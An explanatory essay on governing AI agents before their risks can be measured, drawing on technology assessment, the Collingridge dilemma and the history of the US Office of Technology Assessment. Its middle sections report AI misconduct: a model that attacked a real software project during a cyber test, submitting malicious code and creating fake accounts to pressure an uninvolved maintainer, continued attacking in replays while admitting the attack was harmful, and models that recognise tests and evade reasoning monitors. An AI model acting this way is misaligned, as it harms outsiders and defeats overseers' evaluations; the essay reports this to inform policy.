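# Governing AI agents before their risks can be measured: lessons from technology assessment

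## What is an AI agent, and why are its risks hard to measure?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, with limited human direction. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can also search a company's records, write and run software, order goods or send messages, because its makers have connected it to other computer systems. The boundary is blurry, and no single definition is generally accepted. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing on agents from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, therefore describes properties that make a system more or less of an agent.

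Companies and governments are deploying AI agents faster than anyone can establish how much harm they may do. Parliaments, regulators and developers therefore have to make decisions with little evidence, as legislatures once did about nuclear power and genetic engineering. Technology assessment and anticipatory governance grew out of those earlier cases. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society and of the choices open to policymakers. The US Congress set up an office for it in 1972, and several European parliaments later founded their own. Anticipatory governance means building a society's capacity to steer a technology while it still can, without relying on exact forecasts. Its advocates want institutions to practise for several possible futures and watch for early signs of each, rather than try to pick the most likely one.

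### From a goal to an act

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that, on its own, can only take in text and produce more text. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a goal and a list of tools, and that carries out any tool request it writes. The model drafts a plan and writes a request. The software executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the model's output indicates that the goal has been met or until something stops it. GAO describes the same cycle as sensing, processing and acting.

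One of GAO's examples is a product return, illustrated here with invented details. A customer tells a shop that her new kettle leaks and asks for another. A chatbot could explain the returns policy, while an agent can search the order database. It finds two kettles, one sent to the customer's home in March and one sent to her mother in May. The next tool needs a single order number, and the model picks the March order, which is the wrong one. The warehouse system accepts the number, sends a replacement to the wrong address and returns a message that the request succeeded, so the model closes the case.

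Chatbots often make mistakes like this, but a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, which the customer can correct. Here the mistake sent out a parcel, and no person had checked the step where it went wrong. The success message made matters worse because it meant only that the warehouse had accepted an order, yet it looked like confirmation in the model's working text. Errors can also persist in long tasks for another reason. A model can work with only so much text at once, so the software periodically condenses the record into a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary describes something wrongly, the model works from that description for the rest of the task.

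### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

One can measure how dangerous the kettle is, and the economist Frank Knight explained why in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar but knows roughly what share will, and can count the breakage as a cost of business. Other hazards don't belong to a large group of similar cases from which anyone could work out the odds. Knight called the measurable hazards risk and the unmeasurable ones uncertainty.

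Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, has stressed a further difficulty: the list of possible outcomes may itself have gaps. The companies that first sold chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants did not underestimate the probability of damage to the ozone layer. Nobody had thought of it. Stirling calls this condition ignorance. (Stirling also has a category of ambiguity, for disputes about which outcomes matter and how to describe them. Those disputes are real, but better measurement would not settle them.)

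Risk here means that one can estimate both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Uncertainty means that one knows the possible outcomes but cannot estimate their probabilities with confidence. Ignorance means that some of the possible outcomes are unknown.

The kettle is an example of risk, because a shop that handles fifty thousand returns a month can check a sample, count the misdirected parcels and calculate their cost. An agent that attacks an uninvolved outsider's computers during a legitimate task is an example of uncertainty. After the summer of 2026, this clearly belongs on the list of possible outcomes, but nobody can say how often to expect it per million ordinary office tasks, because the best-documented cases come from security tests with safeguards switched off. Ignorance is harder to illustrate, since a hazard that one can name no longer belongs in that category. One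 can only point to where unlisted outcomes probably lie, for instance among thousands of agents from rival firms that bargain with and react to one another in combinations no tester has run.

Stirling argues that in official risk assessment, institutions under pressure to produce a number tend to treat all of these conditions as risk. This mistake is easy to make with agents, because tests of agents produce numbers.

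### Why tests miss so much

Developers are fairly open about the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) says, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by staying within the limits they set. OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, and it explains where each falls short.

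The most obvious problem is that tests cover too few situations. GAO pointed out that many existing evaluation methods do not suit agents because they leave out how an agent interacts with other systems. The returns agent could pass a thousand test cases and still fail the customer with two kettles if no test case included such a customer. As an agent gains access to more systems, any test can cover only a smaller share of the situations it might face.

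A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can bias the result in either direction. It may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects that its conduct is being examined, or worse if it thinks the setting is simulated and nobody can be hurt. More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real use, but they still list evaluation awareness as a limitation of their method, along with the narrow range of scenarios.

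Severe failures may also be too rare to show up in testing. A failure that happens once in a hundred thousand tasks will probably not appear in a few hundred test runs, but a popular agent completes a hundred thousand tasks quickly.

Real use may reveal risks that tests miss, but only if someone has kept the records and looks in the right place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. In August, while assembling files for an outside reviewer, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a batch of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened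 the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about those four cases, but even in a developer's own records, mostly of tests and training, an incident went unnoticed for seven months.

Customers' use is harder to survey. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to work out what agents do from 177,000 of the tools they use. This is a sensible proxy, but a catalogue of tools shows much more about what agents are equipped to do than about what went wrong when they did it.

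Finally, the agent in use may not be the agent that was tested. Standard tests cap how much computing an agent may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A customer who allows more computing than the tester did is, in effect, running a stronger agent. New models also arrive quickly. In September 2025 GAO cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30 per cent of software development tasks unaided. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, described agents that could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. The two results come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend, but they do show how quickly a figure in an official briefing can become outdated.

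Sometimes the available tests are not hard enough to find the limits of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released its model Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the test results, past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

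### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The upper limit matters because much of the current confidence depends on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it already knows about carries little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It also claims that it is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that appears in all situations. Four considerations support this last claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training that the current models received, and a direct assessment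 of those models. Anthropic judges that each consideration alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim only to the extent that they are independent. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the report's limitations, the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from direct assessment could both weaken.

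Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the result "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

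Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

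So the reviewers accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. These positions are consistent, just as a doctor can believe that a patient is healthy and also that the test the patient took could not have found the disease. But limited capability protects people only while it lasts, and METR had reported in June that its own hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. The review was also a lightweight reading of one company's document, so it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that the danger is small or as evidence that it is large.

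### The July incident and its replays

More direct evidence came three days later. UK AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of cyber capabilities. At the time, the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what a model could do. (Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.) The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing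 to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so this may have been an honest mistake. If so, giving the model better information about who is real would be an easy remedy.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers took the record of the run, cut it off at key moments, including the point just before the model submitted its code, and condensed it into the kind of summary that agents use on long tasks. The summary called real people "personas", so they replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to sixteen clarifications which stated or suggested that the maintainer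 was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. The model continued from there, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions and no connection to the outside world. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope. They ran 225 replays of each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

The replays gave little support to the honest-mistake explanation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all sixteen clarifications in place. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. This stopped most of the attacks, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

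Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model can give the right answer and still do the wrong thing because of "motivated reasoning", which drifts towards whatever conclusion lets the task go on. They catalogued fifteen kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Some were circular, such as the argument that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. In about one in eight answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the date was correct. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but they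 had little information about the training and say that their evidence on this point is indirect.

One concern about the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was, in a sense, correct. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it remarked on the simulation so often. For Mythos 5, they think the effect is too small to overturn the findings, and the original incident took place on the real internet. The results also depended on the wording of the questions. Six of seven models showed a gap between what they said and what they did when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but the gap was clear in only three when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

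To see whether the incident was a fluke, the team also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with an uninvolved outsider the model could attack. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
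|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
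| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Reading these results as a safety ranking would be the mistake Stirling describes. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but its reasoning suggests that this was mainly because an attack looked too difficult, and difficulty may not deter the next model. Opus 4.8 ran out of text capacity in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 per cent may well be too low. The fall from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models may be progress, but Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot tell how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret.

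The replays also suggest a weakness in monitoring. Developers often have a second model read an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, but this check can miss harmful actions when the agent has convinced itself that they are innocent. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the check would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### What people can already measure

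Some aspects of agents' behavior can still be measured. Evaluators have covered task success best. They can say with some precision which software and security tasks a given agent completes, though they struggle to find the upper limit of what it can do. A firm can also measure its own agents' routine errors by checking a sample of their work.

Investigators can reconstruct known incidents step by step, and METR's June report plots them by how far the agent overstepped its bounds and how deceptive it was. The list is growing, and now includes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. But it doesn't show how often agents had the opportunity to do similar harm, which is needed to calculate a useful rate. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts isn't such a rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no such opportunity.

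Misuse by people can be partly measured. UK AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks in controlled settings and has a method for testing how much they help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. These tests measure what a criminal could get from a model, but not how many criminals try or how much damage they add to what they would have done anyway.

Nobody knows the probability of severe harm from agents in ordinary use, or has a tested way to predict an agent's conduct at work from its conduct in a simulation. Even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete for large numbers of agents acting together, where experiments have only begun to show effects such as cheating that spreads from one agent to another. The premise that agents have arrived before anyone can measure their risks is therefore about right for catastrophes but too strong for minor errors such as misdirected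 orders. Better records of use would reduce the uncertainty, but much of that evidence will come only once agents are in wide use. By then, according to the argument known as the Collingridge dilemma, the technology will have become hard to change.

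## Does waiting for evidence make AI agents harder to control?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known argument that waiting for evidence makes a technology harder to control, now called the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that people can change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

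The argument links two premises. The information premise is that nobody knows enough about a new technology's harmful social effects to justify controlling it. The power premise is that by the time the effects are obvious, firms have invested in the technology, users have rearranged their work around it, and both will resist change. If a society could discover the harm in a laboratory, it would still be able to act when the results came in. But people mostly learn what a technology does to society by using it widely, which also makes it hard to change, so waiting for good evidence usually means letting the technology become harder to control.

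Collingridge concluded only that control is difficult. He spent much of the book on ways to make it easier, such as preferring decisions that people can easily correct.

### Lead in petrol

One of his cases was lead in petrol. In 1921 an engineer at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Refiners could have done without lead then, but carmakers went on to design engines that needed higher-octane fuel, and refiners built plants around lead as the cheapest way to supply it. By the 1970s, when governments began to act on evidence of harm from ordinary exhaust fumes, removing the lead meant changing cars, refineries and fuel together. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996.

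The history fits the information premise less well. Lead was a known poison, and workers who made the additive died of it in 1924. But nobody had good evidence about small doses over many years, and few people outside the industry were looking for it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recalls that the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for the additive's manufacturer. People knew too little about lead partly because of who paid for the research, and waiting longer would not have fixed that.

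### Are agents already entrenched?

A technology becomes entrenched when investment, habits, standards and interests make it hard to change. AI agents are a recent product, so they may not be very entrenched yet.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. A government that restricts agents now therefore restricts a much larger business than it would have in 2024. Revenue is not sunk investment, but it pays for data centres. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, warns that investors may finance infrastructure faster than anyone gets value from it, and that governments may respond only once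 everyone depends on it. The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not test this claim.

Collingridge described a similar pattern in electricity. Planners built extra capacity in case demand grew, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. The same could happen with data centres. But a data centre that runs agents can also run chatbots or weather models, so this investment commits its owners to AI in general more than to agents.

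Technical standards are forming too. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to an industry foundation. A shared format makes it easier to replace one company's model with another's, so customers depend less on a single supplier. But it also leads more business software to include a ready-made connection for agents, which makes removing agents altogether harder. The first version had no standard way to check whether an agent was authorised to use a tool. The maintainers added one in March 2025, when relatively few systems depended on the format. Making the same change today would probably be much harder, because more systems would have to be updated.

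The evidence on lost skills is thin. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that some software developers declined to join a trial measuring how much AI speeds up their work, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. This shows a habit of using AI, but it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to work without it. In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. In colonoscopies done without the tool, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study was observational, and the tool was an image-recognition system rather than an agent.

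Organised interests are easier to document. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a US political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, observe that leading AI companies often describe a race for general AI, and that this story is frequently used to limit oversight. Collingridge also listed competition among his obstacles, because rivals competing on the same path stop looking for other paths. These interests do not always win; California, for example, adopted safety obligations for developers of the most advanced models in 2025.

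Agents are already entrenched financially and politically and partly entrenched through standards, but perhaps not yet through the loss of human skills. A company can often switch to a new model within days, but it would find it much harder to take back the work it has handed over to agents, or the system access they need to do it.

### How fast the technology is moving

How long a government can safely wait depends partly on how much the technology changes in the meantime. The best public evidence on the pace of change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024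 and October 2025. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and an estimate of only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

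AI's share of the credit is also in dispute. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

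If computing power stays fixed, AI has to make the researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. If the company also doubles its research computing power, AI only has to double their productivity. More productive researchers give a company good reason to buy them more computing power, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. This matters for control because a government can limit computing power more easily than the help researchers get from a model.

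Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also noted that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends entirely on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

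In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, outsiders with unusually good access took nearly four months to raise the possibility publicly.

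The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If the pace of progress has doubled and stays there, a law that takes as long today will arrive after more than six years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. At the bottom of METR's range, the difference would hardly matter. METR also measured how fast one company's models improve, not how fast banks and hospitals come to depend on them. A more direct effect of faster progress is that evidence goes out of date sooner. By the time a careful two-year study of today's agents is finished, few people may still use them.

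### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming hard to change, and the report adds that rules can become hard to change too.

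Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the amount of evidence a government demands is a policy choice, and that a very high standard favours inaction. Their main reason is that evidence accumulates unevenly. Developers hold much of it and choose what to release. Harms that are easy to count get more study than diffuse ones, and harms without precedent have no record. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect some risks because they are hard to study, however serious they are. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list fifteen such regulatory goals.

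The tobacco comparison is the weaker part of this argument. It shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but many people who ask for evidence about AI sincerely want to know. The point about who holds the evidence is stronger because it applies even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible commercial reason, and arguably a sensible safety reason too, but the redaction prevents a parliament from checking for itself the most important finding about the pace of AI research.

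Waiting can also eliminate a source of evidence. To measure how agents affect software work, researchers need developers who will work without agents, and METR has already had trouble finding such developers. If nearly every firm uses agents, there will be no group without them left for comparison.

### The case against acting early

Adam Thierer took the opposing view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. There are four main arguments for applying this view to agents.

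Early rules may address the wrong harm. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose labels cover very different activities. A rule based on such a label can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. For example, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

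Rules may also protect companies that are already large. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), examined more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. A small firm that builds agents could lose out in the same way to a rival with a large legal department.

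Holding back a technology can mean losing very large benefits, and the loss is hard to see. Collingridge considered nuclear power a prime example of his dilemma. Yet Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, against about 4,000 deaths that experts projected over time from the Chernobyl accident. By his calculation, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, had three Chernobyls a year and still saved lives. This counts only deaths, not the land and homes that people had to abandon. The good safety record of nuclear power elsewhere also owes a lot to very strict controls. Still, the comparison is a serious warning against assuming that holding a technology back is the safe option.

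Rules also become entrenched. Firms pay to comply, advisers build careers on the details, and companies that have complied may not want newcomers to face easier rules. Still, early rules are not always hard to change. In November 2025, fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed to loosen its digital rules, including the Act. But Ojanen and colleagues attribute the proposal to geopolitical competition, so it doesn't show that regulators change rules when they learn the rules have failed.

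Defenders of early regulation often reply that good rules help innovation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, give aviation and thalidomide as examples. In 1959, the chance of a fatal accident on a flight in the United States or Canada was about 1 in 25,000. In the United States and Europe it is now about 1 in 29 million. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, led the United States to require rigorous drug trials. These examples support regulation in general better than they support early regulation. Aviation had been a business for decades before most of that improvement, and regulators learned from crashes. The tougher drug trial rules also came after a disaster. But the thalidomide case partly supports acting early, because the United States largely escaped the disaster under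 an older law that already required approval before sale, which an official had refused to give.

### How often are early warnings wrong?

The case for waiting would be much stronger if most early warnings turned out to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed this question in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. Critics had complained that the first volume collected only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for alleged false alarms and checked whether a government had regulated a risk that later proved not to exist.

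They found 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be genuine: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. Most of the others were real risks, questions that science had not settled, alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. The four mistakes mainly cost money, but in the swine flu campaign the government also vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

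Four out of 88 can't be read as an error rate, because the 88 are only cases that somebody had complained about, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. The count also depends on the definition of a false alarm, which excludes expensive rules against real but tiny risks and rules whose justification remains unproven after thirty years. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who put the burden of proof on those raising the alarm, examined many environmental scares in *But Is It True?* (1995) and found little support for most of them. No review of this kind can count the harmless technologies that governments stopped too early for anyone to find out they were harmless.

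The review refutes the claim that there is a long list of proven false alarms. But a parliament cannot use it to judge how likely a warning about AI agents is to be wrong, particularly since most of the review's cases concern health and the environment.

### Knowledge and control come in degrees

Industrial countries have made cars cleaner and flying very safe, so the Collingridge dilemma is wrong if taken literally to mean that governments never control a technology well. Genus and Stirling report the scholar Asle Kiran's criticism that the dilemma separates early from late too simply, because designers and users keep shaping a technology throughout its development. They add that "control" makes technology sound like a machine with one operator. Their own main complaint is that Collingridge's readers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his proposals for dealing with it.

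Parson makes the objection more useful by asking how much people knew and how much control they had in particular cases. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators need not wait to see what a new kind of engine does, because chemists already understand the effects of the gases it emits. In nuclear power and aviation, people knew little about rare disasters but had strong control, because a few competent organisations ran the systems and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. The hardest cases came when scientists discovered a new way of causing harm after the product was already in use everywhere, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. Parson expects a new way of causing harm to be a better predictor of trouble than the novelty of the technology.

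Agents do not fit neatly into any one of these groups. When an agent breaks into a computer or sends money to a fraudster, the harm is familiar, and so are many of the defences. The effects of thousands of agents reacting to one another are much less familiar. Control over agents is also uneven. A few companies develop the most capable models, which gives governments someone to regulate, but millions of customers decide what agents may do. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back.

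### When waiting is the better choice

Waiting makes sense when mistakes are small, visible and easy to put right. A shop whose agent sends the wrong kettle will hear about it within days and can send the right one. A law on AI agents that handle returns would add little to ordinary consumer law and would probably be out of date before it took effect.

Waiting must also produce evidence before the technology becomes much harder to change. A parliament that waits two years will know more at the end if somebody records incidents and studies how people use agents in the meantime. Otherwise, it may learn mostly what companies choose to publish.

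Waiting for evidence only works if people can still act on it when it arrives. Delay does little harm if a regulator already has the legal authority to stop a product and a hospital still has staff who can do the work without it. Delay becomes more harmful each year that the hospital doesn't replace those staff as they leave.

The case for waiting also depends on the proposed rule. There is good reason to wait if the proposal is a hard-to-repeal ban on a category nobody can define, for a harm nobody has described, even if the danger could be serious. The case is weaker when the proposal is a duty to report incidents, because the reports provide the missing evidence and a legislature can repeal the duty fairly easily. It is very weak for an agent with unsupervised control over part of a power grid, where the first clear evidence of a problem could be a blackout.

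## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why did Congress close it?

A parliament that waits for evidence about a technology needs somebody to collect and explain that evidence. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to do this. OTA was an assessment body, a standing organisation that carries out technology assessment for a parliament or the public, and governments abroad imitated it. Congress closed it in 1995, though even some of the people who wanted to close it said it did good work.

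### Why Congress wanted its own experts

The idea came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science in the 1960s. He was worried about pollution and wanted a way to spot the harmful side effects of new technologies early. In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out what a technology does to them, even in hindsight, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Other critics called the plan "technology harassment".

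Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues from the hearings and debates that rivalry with the president did more to get the bill passed than the desire for early warning. Early warning alone would probably not have been enough. Congress kept having to vote on expensive technical projects, such as a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system, and relied heavily on experts from the agencies that wanted the money. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

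Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, did not want the new office to answer to the president too. The draft bill let the president appoint four of the governing board's eleven members, and Brooks calculated that seven would end up under presidential influence. The House gave control of the board to members of Congress instead, then passed the bill 256 to 118. President Nixon signed it in October 1972, and OTA opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its first director.

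OTA therefore began with two jobs. The Act required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which meant studying issues before they came to a vote. Many of the members who supported OTA wanted help with upcoming votes.

### The board, the council and the staff

Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the office's board. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new two-year Congress. The board appointed the director, approved each study and its budget, and decided whether to release the result.

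Members seem to have used that last power with some restraint, though it could have allowed censorship. In a 1994 talk archived in *The OTA Legacy*, Peter Blair, an assistant director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), described a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair saw no inconsistency, because the vote certified only that OTA had considered the relevant interests and had the work properly reviewed.

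OTA's outside advisory council consisted of ten public members, mostly eminent scientists and executives, and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers research questions from members of Congress. Daddario had hoped that outsiders would warn Congress about technologies it was overlooking. But the board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the council to meet, because Senator Edward Kennedy wanted it for his health subcommittee. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975, complaining that OTA was neglecting long-term effects in favour of immediate problems.

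OTA had a small staff, with a legal cap of 143 permanent employees in its last decade (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020), and temporary staff brought the total to about 200. About 40 per cent of the researchers were temporary, which let OTA hire people for the subject at hand. Contractors wrote many of the early reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, so OTA's own employees took over most of the writing. The budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. In total, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications.

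### From a request to a report

In the early 1990s, OTA studied how much it costs to develop a new drug. Congressional committees had worried about drug prices for thirty years. Critics accused drug companies of profiteering from publicly funded research, while defenders pointed to the cost and risk of bringing a drug to market.

A study of this kind began with a request from a committee chair. OTA preferred that the committee's senior minority member also support the request, and it usually checked with other committees that might feel the study overlapped with their work. OTA received many more requests than it could accept. If the director thought a study was feasible and interest in it was broad enough, he sent a proposal to the board.

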